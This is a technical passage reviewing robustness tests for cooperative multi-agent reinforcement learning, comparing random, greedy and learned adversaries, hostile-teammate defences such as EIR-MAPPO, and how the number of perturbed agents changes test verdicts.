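An attacker who can reach the link may change messages instead of blocking them. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) tests attacks on the messages that a single agent receives, in five environments and with two communication methods, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the agent's network. In almost all scenarios, choosing the messages deliberately did at least as much damage as choosing them at random. The complete attack was the most effective one tested in only half of the scenarios, where it improved on the other attacks by 42% on average.

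Making an agent change its action does not necessarily harm the team, because the new action may be just as good. Some attacked teams scored higher than they did without an attack, which Standen and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were not well trained. Random message loss is a poor test of this threat, because the attacker chooses when to interfere and what the agent will believe. The victim still runs its own policy, unlike an agent whose actions an attacker controls directly.

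### What a random-action test covers

A damaged command could in principle reach the actuator as a random value. Most communication protocols prevent this with error detection, which discards damaged packets and turns them into missing ones. Random replacement is then a realistic model mainly for equipment without such checks, and for agents whose software makes them move randomly when they have no instructions. It is also a rough substitute for brief gaps in which the actuator applies zero, though the added noise makes the test harsher. For other losses, a simulator can reproduce the actual response:

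| Failure | What to simulate |
|---|---|
| Lost command, actuator applies zero | Replace the action with zero for as long as the link is down |
| Lost command, actuator holds | Repeat the last action that arrived |
| Lost command, machine enters a safe mode | Run the programmed response, including its timeouts |
| Lost message between two agents | Remove the message, fill the gap as the real software would, and let the policy choose |
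| Failed transmitter | Remove all of one agent's messages in the same steps |

The traffic agents in Li and colleagues' study use messages from neighbouring agents, so the simulator could already be used to test message loss, but none of the study's 13 disturbances does this. The closest are the observation tests, which add noise to what agents observe, whereas a lost message leaves an agent with old information or none.

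## Hostile interference: greedy tests against adversaries that learn

A jammed motor or a lost packet harms the team only by accident, but an intruder who takes over a drone can look for the most harmful commands. Greedy replacement is an easy way to imitate such an intruder. A learned adversary takes more work because the tester has to train it against the finished team.

### What the attacker controls

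In distributed computing, a component with a Byzantine failure may do anything, including the worst thing possible. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to an attacker that picks one agent at the start of an episode and decides all of its actions until the end. The other agents don't know which teammate is hostile, or whether any is. They see only their own observations, and their policies stay fixed during the attack.

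Because the policies are fixed, the tester can treat the healthy agents as part of the environment. If the attacker controls agent i and picks action b, the next state has the probability

$$P_i(s'\mid s,\mathbf{h},b)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\Big[\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a_j\mid h_j)\Big]P\big(s'\mid s,(b,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

The adversary's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. Finding the worst attack is then an ordinary single-learner reinforcement-learning problem that an algorithm such as PPO can work on. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that a worst-case adversary exists for every fixed team, but training may still produce a weaker one.

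| Source of the substitute | What the tester needs | Main cost | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The allowed actions | A set of test episodes | Average damage from arbitrary actions |
| Greedy | A Q-function or the policy's action probabilities | A search over actions at every hit | Damage from actions that look worst one at a time |
| Learned adversary | Many episodes with the finished team, and its reward | A training run for each attacked agent | Damage from the best attack that training found |
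| Exact worst case | A complete model of the environment and the policies | Practical only for small problems | The lowest possible return |

A learned adversary is usually stronger than a greedy one, yet it needs less access to the team's software. It doesn't need the critic or the action probabilities, as long as it can train against the team.

Random, greedy and learned attacks all give an upper limit on the worst-case return but no lower limit. Suppose a team scores 80 under random replacement, 70 under greedy replacement and 40 against a learned adversary. The worst case is 40 or less, and it could be zero. A low score proves a weakness exists, because the tester has an attack that exploits it, but a high score may mean either that the team is robust or that the adversary learned badly.

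Training several adversaries and reporting the lowest return makes the second explanation less likely. Li, Guo and colleagues attack each agent with five random seeds, for a total of 20 attacks on a team of four, but they report the average. The strongest of the 20 may do considerably more damage than that average.

### What an adversary can learn

Unlike greedy replacement, a learned adversary can plan several attacks ahead. In the earlier two-step example, planning ahead raised the expected loss from 0.40 to 4.26.

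An adversary that can choose when to strike can also do far more damage with the same number of hits. Suppose a 200-step episode contains ten critical steps at which a wrong action reduces the return by 5 units, while at any other step it reduces the return by 0.1. If these losses add up, 20 hits at random steps reduce the return by 6.9 units on average, because an average of only one hit falls on a critical step. An adversary that recognises the critical steps can reduce it by 51 units with the same 20 hits. In the one-agent test in the 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues, the learned adversary cannot choose when to strike because it acts at every step.

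If the attacker can switch between agents, it can also learn which one to use at each moment, for example the drone nearest to a wall.

The most distinctive skill is steering, in which the hostile agent's behaviour leads healthy teammates to respond badly. Li, Guo and colleagues demonstrate it in a StarCraft battle of four marines against three enemies. A marine cannot shoot its allies here, so a hostile one can only withhold its help and mislead the others. Without its help, the sides are still even at three against three.

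Against a MADDPG team, the hostile marine walked away from the fight and two teammates followed it, leaving one marine to face all three enemies. A more robust team had learned to let weakened units fall back while healthier ones covered them. The adversary exploited this by moving forward as if to help. Two half-healthy marines retreated, and the enemy killed a weaker one they had left exposed.

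Random and greedy replacement can mislead teammates too, but only by chance, since neither method selects actions for their effect on what teammates do later. To measure the steering of teammates separately, a tester could compare results from the disabled-agent test and the hostile one. If a team wins 80% of battles with a passive marine and 30% with a hostile one, active interference accounts for the 50-point difference.

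### Greedy and learned attacks in StarCraft

Studies of StarCraft teams often combine greedy and learned attacks. The training method ROMANCE (Yuan et al., 2023) uses a population of attackers that learn when to attack and pick the action with the lowest estimated value. According to *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ROMANCE trains these attackers to lower the team's return and to differ from one another, using an evolutionary procedure to search for new kinds of attack. The variety matters because a team that trains against one attacker may learn to counter only that attacker.

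The Wolfpack attack also selects which agents to target: first one agent, then the teammates that would help it. This disrupts the team's ability to compensate for a single failure, which an attack on one fixed agent leaves intact. WALL, the training method whose results appeared in the disabled-agent comparison, prepares teams for this attack.

Lee, Kang and colleagues question the value estimates on which both attacks rely. QMIX assumes that an action with a higher value for one agent never makes the team worse off, whatever the others do. The earlier example of two drones on a collision course breaks this assumption, because veering left is good only if the other drone does the same. QMIX cannot represent all four outcomes correctly, so its estimates for non-optimal actions can be unreliable. In the recorded battles, attacks based on these estimates often made units shuffle back and forth,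 which did limited harm.

Their own attack is designed to make one part of the team irrelevant to the other, without regard to value. It splits the agents into two groups and hides each from the other. At some steps, it replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that minimise the mutual information between the groups' actions, a measure of how well one group's actions predict the other's. With eight marines, the attacked units retreated from the fight. In the team of ten, the attack drove the healer away from the units that needed it.

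Teams trained with WALL usually did well against the Wolfpack attack but much worse against the interaction-breaking attack. A good score against the attack used in training is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. However, the interaction-breaking attack disturbs observations as well as actions, which may partly explain its larger effect.

Training against a more carefully aimed attack does not always give better protection. Lee, Kang and colleagues trained versions of their method with three kinds of observation attack, then tested them with one agent disabled. With eight marines, the team won 88.4% of battles when the training attack hid the other group completely, 78.1% when it added Gaussian noise, and 38.5% when it shifted observations in a deliberately harmful direction. In the last case, the team may have learned to resist misleading information, which is little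 help when a teammate is missing.

### When random noise does more damage

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare attacks on eight tasks. Their method, AdapAM, learns to choose one victim agent at each step and a harmful action for it to take. It then gives the victim false observations that lead it to that action. They argue that real attackers can rarely control an agent's actions directly.

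The table compares AdapAM with random noise on every agent's observations and with a learned adversary that directly controls one fixed agent's actions. All three act at every step. Each cell gives the win rate of an ordinary QMIX team, then that of a team trained with ROMANCE.

| Team | No attack | Noise on all agents | Learned control of one fixed agent | AdapAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | 100% / 94% | 6% / 10% | 25% / 22% | 0% / 0% |
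| 9 mixed units | 100% / 91% | 0% / 0% | 17% / 19% | 0% / 0% |
| 24 zerglings and banelings | 100% / 90% | 16% / 21% | 36% / 33% | 22% / 24% |
| 27 marines | 94% / 84% | 23% / 25% | 39% / 37% | 28% / 29% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% / 91% | 0% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 0% / 0% |
| Football, three against one | 100% / 98% | 0% / 10% | 16% / 16% | 0% / 0% |

In every row, random noise did more damage than learned control of one agent. The same was true of the two remaining tasks, in which agents navigate to landmarks and cannot win or lose. In the two largest teams, noise also did more damage than AdapAM, probably because noise disturbs all 27 marines at every step and AdapAM disturbs only one.

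The expected order, with learned attacks as the most harmful, therefore holds only if the learned adversary can reach the same agents as the random one, equally often and by the same means. Acting randomly is then one of the strategies it could learn, so successful training cannot leave it weaker than the random adversary. If the attacks differ in any of these respects, the comparison mostly measures that difference.

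Attackers also care about avoiding detection. Chen and colleagues ran a detector that predicts each agent's normal actions and flags unusual ones. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. For the 27 marines, it scored 0.91 against noise on all agents, 0.65 against learned control of one agent and 0.36 against AdapAM. If an operator shuts down or isolates suspicious agents, AdapAM could be the greater threat to this team, although it does slightly less damage per battle.

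ROMANCE training lowered the teams' undisturbed win rate by between 2 and 10 points and gave almost no protection. Part of the reason may be that ROMANCE prepares teams for altered actions, while noise and AdapAM work through observations. But learned control of one agent does alter actions, and the training changed the win rate under that attack by at most 3 points in either direction. ROMANCE's attackers intervene only at selected moments, so its teams may have had little practice with a teammate that is hostile throughout.

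### Agents that estimate who is hostile

If a healthy agent cannot tell which teammates are hostile, a hostile one can steer it when it trusts them all, but trusting none gives up the benefits of teamwork, even though most teammates are usually healthy. Li, Guo and colleagues propose EIR-MAPPO, a method in which each agent estimates from experience who is hostile and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

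They treat the problem as a Bayesian game, a game in which players have hidden types and form beliefs about them. Here an agent's type θ is 1 if it is hostile and 0 if it is healthy. An ideal agent would update its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta\mid h_i)\propto p(\theta)\,p(h_i\mid\theta)$$

The updated probability of each possibility is proportional to its probability before the episode, multiplied by the probability of the observations if that possibility were true. Half of the training episodes have no hostile agent, and in the other half each agent is equally likely to be the hostile one. After ruling itself out, a healthy agent in a team of four therefore starts with a 1 in 7 belief that a particular teammate is hostile.

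Suppose that teammate now makes a move that a hostile agent would make 50% of the time and a healthy one 5% of the time. The odds that it is hostile rise from 1:6 to 10:6, a probability of 62.5%. A second such move raises them to 100:6, or 94%.

Suppose trusting the teammate returns 10 units if it is healthy and 0 if it is hostile, while caution returns 6 and 4. Trust has the higher expected return as long as the agent's belief that the teammate is hostile is below 50%, so the agent should become cautious after the first strange move. A policy that commits to trust based on the initial odds would average 8.6 units over all such episodes but get nothing whenever the teammate is hostile.

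Exact updates require knowing how the teammates and the adversary behave, which a deployed agent does not. EIR-MAPPO replaces them with a neural network that has a memory of past observations. Training works as follows:

1. The program decides at the start of each episode which agent is hostile, if any.
2. At every step, each agent's belief network estimates who is hostile from that agent's observations so far.
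3. Each policy receives this estimate along with the observations and chooses an action. If an agent is hostile, the adversary's action replaces its choice.
4. After the episode, the adversary learns to lower the return, the belief network learns from the correct answer, and the team learns to raise the return.

For each agent, the belief network minimises

$$L=-\theta\log p-(1-\theta)\log(1-p)$$

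where p is its estimate that the agent is hostile. If the agent is in fact hostile, an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.30, so the network pays heavily for confident mistakes.

The adversary has to learn faster than the team, or the team would prepare for attacks that are too weak. A higher learning rate made training unstable in some cases, so Li, Guo and colleagues update the adversary more often instead. In their smallest task, the team updates its policies only every tenth round.

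That task shows why the best response to a hostile teammate may have to be random. Two agents play 100 rounds and score when their actions match in one state or differ in the other. A hostile player could prevent any predictable partner from ever scoring. A partner that picks each action with probability one half scores in half of the rounds on average, whatever the hostile player does.

Tessler and colleagues' result that a deterministic optimal policy exists does not apply here, because healthy and hostile teammates act in the same step and each side's best action depends on the other's. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore advise against combining their method with MADDPG, which trains deterministic policies.

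### Results and limits of the method

Li, Guo and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in the two-player game, in a task where four agents collect food on a grid, and in the four-marine battle. They trained a new adversary against each finished team. In all three, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest return achievable under attack, which is 50 in the game, 1.0 in the food task and 20 in the battle. It did about as well as an ideal version that knows from the start who is hostile.

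The experiments also included agents that act randomly at every step, disturbed observations, and adversaries trained against other teams. EIR-MAPPO's average return across all these disturbances was higher than the baselines' by 5.8% in the game, 5.9% in the food task and 25.5% in the battle. A method trained only against false observations did badly against hostile actions, while EIR-MAPPO withstood false observations without having been trained on them. According to the paper, this is because false observations do harm only by changing actions. This partly answers the objection that attackers rarely control actions directly, but preparing for one hostile agent may not help when noise affects the whole team.

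The attacks did not always rank as expected in the two-player game either. The paper attributes this to the game's two deterministic solutions, which let a fixed attack and a fixed team match by chance and produce a high return.

Without an attack, EIR-MAPPO performed about as well as MAPPO. Two features of the training help preserve this performance. Half of the episodes contain no adversary, and the experimenters saved versions of the team that had become more robust without losing cooperative reward. The main drawback is extra computation, since every update of the team requires several updates of the adversary.

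It is less clear how much the beliefs themselves contribute. The closest comparison is a version without the belief network, which did worse under attack. But in the two-player game the policy networks have no memory, so removing the belief network also removes the agent's only record of past moves. A policy with memory might learn to recognise hostile behaviour from the reward alone, though the correct answers given in training should make it easier to recognise.

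The theory guarantees that acting on beliefs does at least as well as acting on the initial odds in the limit of infinite time, when the beliefs have converged on the truth, but a battle may end long before then. An adversary that behaves exactly like a healthy agent also produces no evidence, so the belief in the example would stay at 1 in 7 until the first harmful move. If that move alone can crash a drone, detecting the attacker afterwards is too late to prevent the crash.

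### Several attackers and other aims

EIR-MAPPO prepares for at most one hostile agent. RADAR, an older method introduced in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021), trains teams for varying numbers of them by drawing the hostile share of the team at random in each phase of training. The healthy and hostile agents take turns learning, and each group stays fixed while the other learns.

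The experiments tested RADAR on teams of 4 and 8 predators hunting prey, and on teams of 4 and 16 agents moving through a simulated factory. RADAR had the best worst-case performance in every setting except the 4-predator hunt, where several ordinary methods matched it. When unfamiliar but cooperative agents made up half of the team, RADAR did slightly worse than the best ordinary methods in three settings and better in the 16-agent factory. The rounding in its training procedure may explain the slightly worse results, because it makes at least one agent hostile in practically every episode.

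Training only for the extreme case, with a single healthy agent, worked poorly. Performance improved quickly at first but fell once the hostile majority learned to block that agent's path.

Phan and colleagues test every method against the same set of previously trained hostile agents. This takes less compute than training new adversaries for each team, and every method faces equally difficult opponents. But an attacker that wasn't trained against the team under test may miss a weakness specific to that team, so a shared set is better for ranking methods than for finding the worst case.

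An attacker may also have a goal other than minimising the team's return, such as diverting a delivery or causing damage slowly enough to avoid notice. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, extend the Bayesian game to a continuous range of hostile aims. To make this manageable, they group adversaries by how the team's ordinary policy performs against them and train agents to respond to a limited number of groups. They report that this method outperforms earlier defences across a wide variety of attacks.

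## All agents or one agent: why the scope of a test can reverse its verdict

In the StarCraft comparison, random noise applied to a whole team did more damage than a trained adversary controlling one agent. Perturbing every agent instead of only one can also change which of two controllers looks better, even if both tests are sound.

### Ten agents and two designs

Suppose ten drones can carry out a task in two ways. In design A, one particular drone does the essential work, and a step succeeds if that drone acts correctly. In design B, the drones share the work, and a step succeeds if at least nine of them act correctly. A perturbed drone always acts wrongly.

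If the tester hits every drone independently at a rate of 0.1, design A succeeds in 90% of steps. Design B succeeds when there is no hit or exactly one:

$$0.9^{10}+10\times 0.1\times 0.9^{9}=0.349+0.387=0.736$$

Design A therefore looks clearly better. If the tester instead perturbs only A's essential drone, at a rate of 0.2, A succeeds in 80% of steps, while B succeeds in every step whichever drone the tester perturbs.

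These two tests also differ in budget, the expected number of hits per step. The table adds two tests that make the budgets equal.

| Test | Budget | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drones, rate 0.1 | 1.0 | 90% | 73.6% |
| A's essential drone, every step | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| All drones, rate 0.02 | 0.2 | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| A's essential drone, rate 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 100% |

With a budget of 1.0, the reversal is as large as possible. With a budget of 0.2, it disappears, because B is slightly ahead even when every drone is in scope. B fails only if two drones go wrong at the same step, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to the square of the rate. Below a rate of about 2.5%, B does better on the all-agents test too.

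The verdict can also change when the tester perturbs two drones instead of one. If the tester perturbs one randomly chosen drone at every step, A succeeds 90% of the time and B always succeeds. With two randomly chosen drones, A succeeds 80% of the time and B always fails.

### Counting the hits

Li and colleagues, who found that robustness in one scope often fails to carry over to the other, call their rate of 0.1 for every agent a small budget and their rate of 0.2 for a single agent a large one. That is true for each agent in scope. Over the whole team, the order is the opposite for any team of more than two:

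| Agents | Hits per step, all agents at 0.1 | Hits per step, one agent at 0.2 | Steps without a hit, all agents at 0.1 | All-agents rate that would match 0.2 hits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 81% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 53% | 0.033 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 9.8% | 0.009 |
| 38 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.005 |

The last three rows match the sizes of the voltage-control networks. On the largest, the all-agents test delivers 19 times as many hits as the one-agent test. It leaves every agent undisturbed in 1.8% of steps, compared with 80% in the one-agent test. If a controller scores lower in the all-agents test, the extra hits alone may explain it.

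A tester can't always match the budgets by hitting the single agent more often. One agent can take at most one hit per step, so at an all-agents rate of 0.1 this works only for teams of up to ten. For larger teams, the tester has to lower the all-agents rate or hit several agents instead of one.

Test reports should therefore give the budget and the scope separately. A full description of the scope says which agents the test can reach, how the tester picked them, and whether they stay the same for the whole episode. Where possible, it is also worth running all four combinations of wide or narrow scope and high or low budget, as in the ten-drone table. Readers can then separate the effects of scope and budget by comparing rows that differ in only one of them.

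### Sums, maximums and interactions

There are two separate reasons why scope can change the ranking. To see the simpler one, let dᵢ be the return the team would lose if the tester hit agent i at every step, and suppose losses grow in proportion to the rate and add up across agents. The losses in the two tests are then

$$L_{\text{all}}=\varepsilon_{\text{all}}\sum_i d_i,\qquad L_{\text{one}}=\varepsilon_{\text{one}}\,d_i$$

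The all-agents test measures the sum of the dᵢ, while a one-agent test on the most important agent measures the largest dᵢ. Suppose two controllers for ten agents have the same undisturbed return. In the concentrated controller, one agent has a dᵢ of 10 and the rest have 0. In the even controller, every agent has a dᵢ of 2. When all agents are perturbed at 0.1, the concentrated controller loses 1 unit and the even one loses 2. When only the most important agent is perturbed, at 0.2, the concentrated controller loses 2 units and the even one loses 0.4.

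If the tester instead averages over all ten possible victims, the losses are 0.2 and 0.4, which puts the controllers in the same order as the all-agents test. When the all-agents loss is the sum of the one-agent losses, the average is that sum divided by ten, so it can't reverse the ranking of two controllers with equal undisturbed returns. Averaging removes the information that the individual agents' scores add to the all-agents result.

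The other reason is that hits can interact, as in design B, where one wrong action does no harm but two at once make the team fail. A tester can detect this by running a one-agent test on every agent and adding up the losses. For design A at a rate of 0.1, the ten losses add up to 10 percentage points, the same as the loss in the all-agents test. For design B, they add up to zero, but the all-agents loss is 26.4 points. A gap like that means the team can handle single errors but not simultaneous ones.

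### Trembling hands and faulty players

Game theory has a separate body of work for each scope. Reinhard Selten introduced the trembling-hand equilibrium in 1975 for players who all make occasional mistakes. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Selten also requires each player's strategy to remain a best reply when the others make independent mistakes. This must hold for at least one sequence of error probabilities that shrinks to zero, with every possible mistake having some chance at each step.

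For example, suppose two robot hands have to lift a tray, and they share a reward of 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise. If both wait, neither gains by lifting alone, so waiting is a Nash equilibrium. But if the other hand lifts by mistake with probability ε, lifting earns ε on average and waiting earns nothing, so only lifting meets Selten's requirement.

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) considers games in which a few players may do anything. In a fault-tolerant equilibrium, each healthy player's strategy must be a best reply no matter what up to k faulty players do or which players they are. Lifting the tray qualifies for k = 1 because it is never worse than waiting, but a faulty partner that waits still reduces the reward to zero. The definition ensures that healthy players have no reason to change their behaviour, but it doesn't ensure that the team succeeds.

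Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) added a condition called immunity, under which up to t players who behave arbitrarily must not reduce what the others receive. (Their full definition also requires that no small coalition can profit by deviating together.) Lifting the tray fails this condition, and waiting meets it only because the hands have no reward to lose. Immunity depends on how much reward is lost, so it can favour a useless policy, whereas the robustness score in this field is the return that remains.

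With ten drones, design B is immune to one faulty drone but not to two. Design A is not immune even to one, because the faulty drone may be the essential one. B also does better than A when all the drones can make mistakes, as long as error rates are close enough to zero. Both lines of theory favour B, but A does better in the all-agents test at an error rate of 0.1. That rate is far from Selten's limit, in which error rates approach zero. Although each drone errs in only 10% of steps, two or more of the ten err in 26% of steps.

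*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* proves that a team's best policy against a fixed group of faulty agents can be deterministic if the group sees the planned actions before it overwrites its own. Randomizing doesn't help the team when the group has already seen which actions were chosen. The proof also assumes no overall limit on hits. With a limit of 20 hits per episode, an attacker would have to keep track of how many it had left.

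### Averaging and the median

A method can handle small errors by every agent well and still fail because of one agent. For example, suppose ten drones have to agree on a direction to fly. At every step, each drone broadcasts a heading, and all ten adopt the average.

If ten broadcasts each have an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, their average has a standard deviation of 0.32 degrees. Their median, or middle value, has a standard deviation of 0.37 degrees, so averaging is slightly more accurate.

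Now suppose one drone always broadcasts 90 degrees, and the other nine start at 0. With averaging, the nine turn to 9 degrees after one step, 47 after seven and 81 after 22. They end up following the stubborn drone completely. With the median, the others stay at 0, even if four of the ten drones are stubborn.

The size of the errors matters as well as the number of drones that make them. If the tester has a 0.1 probability of replacing each broadcast with a random heading, and the drones otherwise agree, the average is wrong in 65% of steps, while the median is exactly right in more than 99.8%. The median therefore does better in replacement tests, whether the test covers one drone or all of them. Averaging does better only when every drone's errors are small, so a controller that does well with slight noise on all agents may do badly in an all-agents test that replaces whole actions.

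### Training for small errors by everyone

The training method M3DDPG prepares agents for small, harmful changes in everyone else's actions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, built it on MADDPG. When agent i learns, the program assumes that every other agent will act in the way that is worst for agent i. Finding the exact worst actions would take too long, so the program moves each of the others' actions a short way in the direction that lowers agent i's Q-value fastest:

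$$a_j^{*}=a_j-\alpha\,\lVert a_j\rVert\,\frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{a_j}Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

The gradient gⱼ gives the direction, and α sets the size of the change relative to the action. The program uses the shifted actions to update both the policy and the critic, so the critic's value estimates account for harmful changes at later steps too.

The researchers tried α values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Even at 0.1, an inverter command of −0.6 would change by only 0.06, whereas replacing the command can change it by as much as 1.4. With larger values of α, learning may break down because the gradient describes the critic accurately only near the original action. With α = 0, the method is ordinary MADDPG.

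M3DDPG trains agents to withstand small deviations by all other agents, but its paper tests them against one agent that may do anything. The experiments used four small games in which two or three cooperating agents face a single opponent, for example to catch it or to keep a message secret from it. The researchers froze each trained team, then trained a new opponent from scratch to minimise the team's reward. M3DDPG teams earned more than MADDPG teams in all four games.

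Preparing for small deviations therefore gave some protection against a large one. However, the deviating agent was an opponent, which the teams had learned to oppose from the start, not a teammate they relied on. Li, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the short gradient step finds only the worst nearby actions, so agents may still do badly against opponents with very different strategies.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* tests M3DDPG against a hostile teammate. In the four-marine battle, the hostile marine lured teammates away as easily in M3DDPG teams as in MADDPG teams. This is evidence that M3DDPG's protection does not extend to one large deviation within the team, but the test may not be quite fair, because M3DDPG was meant for continuous actions and a marine's actions are discrete.

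The same paper argues that methods of this kind make agents too cautious because they prepare each agent for all its teammates being hostile, although an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team.

*ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) addresses the short gradient step instead. It also prepares each agent for the worst change in the others' policies, but searches for that change with a convex relaxation, which replaces the neural network with a simpler approximation whose minimum a computer can find. This search may find harmful behaviour that a single gradient step misses. The method still treats all the other agents as adversaries, so the objection about excessive caution also applies.

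### Noise on all agents and on some

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 60 simulated tasks for testing robustness and reports tests in both scopes. It illustrates the two scopes with a four-legged robot, where one leg may malfunction or noise may affect all four.

Their multi-agent experiments used a running robot whose six joints are divided between two agents. They trained MAPPO and IPPO, a version of PPO in which each agent learns independently, and disturbed the observations, actions or rewards of both agents. Both algorithms did worse. In a supplementary experiment, they disturbed only part of a MAPPO team, saw a smaller drop in performance, and concluded that partial attacks are less harmful than full ones.

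This result is weaker evidence about scope than it seems. The partial test disturbed one of two agents, and Gu and colleagues do not mention making the noise stronger to compensate. If the losses from each disturbed agent add together, disturbing one instead of two should halve the loss on average. The noise was also present during training, so the scores partly reflect how well the agents learned in noisy conditions. Since the partial test covered only MAPPO, it can't show whether the ranking of the two algorithms depends on scope.

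The same benchmark separates two other factors, strength and frequency, more carefully in tests on a four-legged robot with a single controller. One experiment disturbs the robot's actions every 50 steps and varies the strength. Another keeps the strength fixed and compares disturbances every 50 and every 100 steps. Stronger disturbances did more harm, and so did more frequent ones. An experiment on scope could likewise fix the total number of disturbances and vary whether they are spread over one agent, two agents or the whole team.

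### Which agent to hit

A one-agent test also requires choosing which agent to perturb. Suppose the tester perturbs the same one of design A's ten drones at every step. A always succeeds when that drone is any of nine, and always fails when it is the tenth. Its success rate is then 90% averaged over the ten possible choices, but 0% in the worst case. A tester who picks one drone at random has a 90% chance of reporting a perfect score.

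The result also depends on how long the tester keeps the same victim. Suppose a mission has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If the tester picks one random victim for the whole mission, design A completes 90% of missions. If the tester picks a new victim at every step, it completes only 12% (0.9²⁰), because the essential drone is likely to be picked at least once. Both tests perturb one drone per step, but changing the victim amounts to testing the whole team over the course of a mission.

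The average score suits accidents if every agent is equally likely to fail. If some agents are more likely to fail because their hardware is older, the tester can give their scores more weight. The worst victim's score suits deliberate attacks, because an intruder has a reason to look for that agent.

Early attacks used a fixed victim. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an attack on one StarCraft agent's observations that cut the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to zero. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the attack choose a new set of victims at every step. Their method, RTCA, works as follows:

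1. Train a new Q-function for the finished team, using episodes that include some random actions.
2. At each step, search for the victims and the joint action with the lowest Q-value. The search starts from 400 random candidates, combines them to make new ones, and keeps those that look more harmful.
3. Slightly alter the victims' observations so that their own policies choose the harmful actions.

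The table shows win rates for QMIX teams with one victim, then with two. The other two attacks also alter observations, but they change victims at random. FGSM only pushes a victim away from its usual action, while PAAD first learns which joint actions harm the team.

| Team | No attack | FGSM, random victims | PAAD, random victims | RTCA, chosen victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | 97% | 90% / 42% | 77% / 52% | 84% / 29% |
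| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 97% | 65% / 13% | 87% / 10% | 52% / 10% |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 90% | 65% / 13% | 65% / 10% | 32% / 0% |
| 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 90% | 61% / 6% | 48% / 16% | 35% / 6% |

RTCA's advantage is clearest when it attacks one victim in a mixed team. Among eight identical marines, PAAD with a random victim did slightly more damage than RTCA. Zhou and Liu suggest that several marines may be equally critical at a given moment, so a randomly chosen marine is often one of them. With two victims, the mixed teams lose nearly every battle even when the victims are random, so choosing them better can make little difference.

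Each win rate comes from 32 battles and has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so the small differences mean little. RTCA also differs from the other methods in how it chooses the harmful actions, so we can't tell from the table how much of its effect comes from its choice of victim.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an attack called Misalign, which selects its victims, with one called Hadamard, which picks them at random. In some tasks, Hadamard does more damage when both attack every agent, but Misalign becomes the stronger attack as the number of victims falls. Scope can therefore reverse the ranking of attacks as well as of controllers. Giving Hadamard the victims that Misalign would have selected increased its damage, so the selection itself makes a difference. Standen and colleagues similarly report that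 attacks with well-chosen victims, timing and messages can harm teams that otherwise appear robust.

In a small team, the tester can try every agent. A team of 38 inverters has 38 possible single victims, 703 pairs and 73,815 groups of four. With 1,000 agents, there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 victims. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that finding the worst group is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

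They give each agent its own perturbation rate εᵢ, so one model covers both scopes. If every εᵢ is 0.1, the model describes an all-agents test, and if one is 0.2 and the rest are zero, it describes a one-agent test.

Training a separate adversary for every candidate group would be far too slow, so the method uses only records of undisturbed episodes to estimate how much damage a worst-case adversary could do. It then picks victims one at a time, with the estimated extra damage as the reward for each pick, and trains an adversary only for the final group. An inaccurate estimate may therefore lead to the wrong victims, but the final score still comes from a real attack. In 17 of 18 tasks, attacking the groups it chose did more damage than attacking those chosen by competing methods.

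A tester can pick the victims greedily, by repeatedly adding the agent that increases the damage most, or train a policy to pick them. Greedy picking can miss agents that are harmless to attack separately but damaging to attack together. Suppose attacking agent 1 alone lowers the team's score by 1, while attacking agents 2 and 3 lowers it by 10 together but not at all separately. A greedy tester choosing two victims takes agent 1 first, so the score falls by only 1 whichever agent it adds next. A trained policy could learn to choose agents 2 and 3 instead.

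Even when a tester can try every agent, the lowest score tends to exaggerate the damage. Suppose ten agents are equally important and each one-agent score has a standard error of 2 units. The lowest of the ten scores will, by chance, be about 3 units below the true value on average. Retesting the agent that produced the lowest score on new episodes removes this bias.

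## The 82,620-run study and what it shows

The ten-drone example shows that scope can reverse a verdict, but not how often this happens with trained controllers. The largest relevant set of measurements comes from a study of robot hands, drones, traffic and voltage control that Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They ran all six action tests on their teams. The published statistics support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that results for one agent and for all agents are "uncorrelated".

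### The design

Li and colleagues describe the experiment in three steps:

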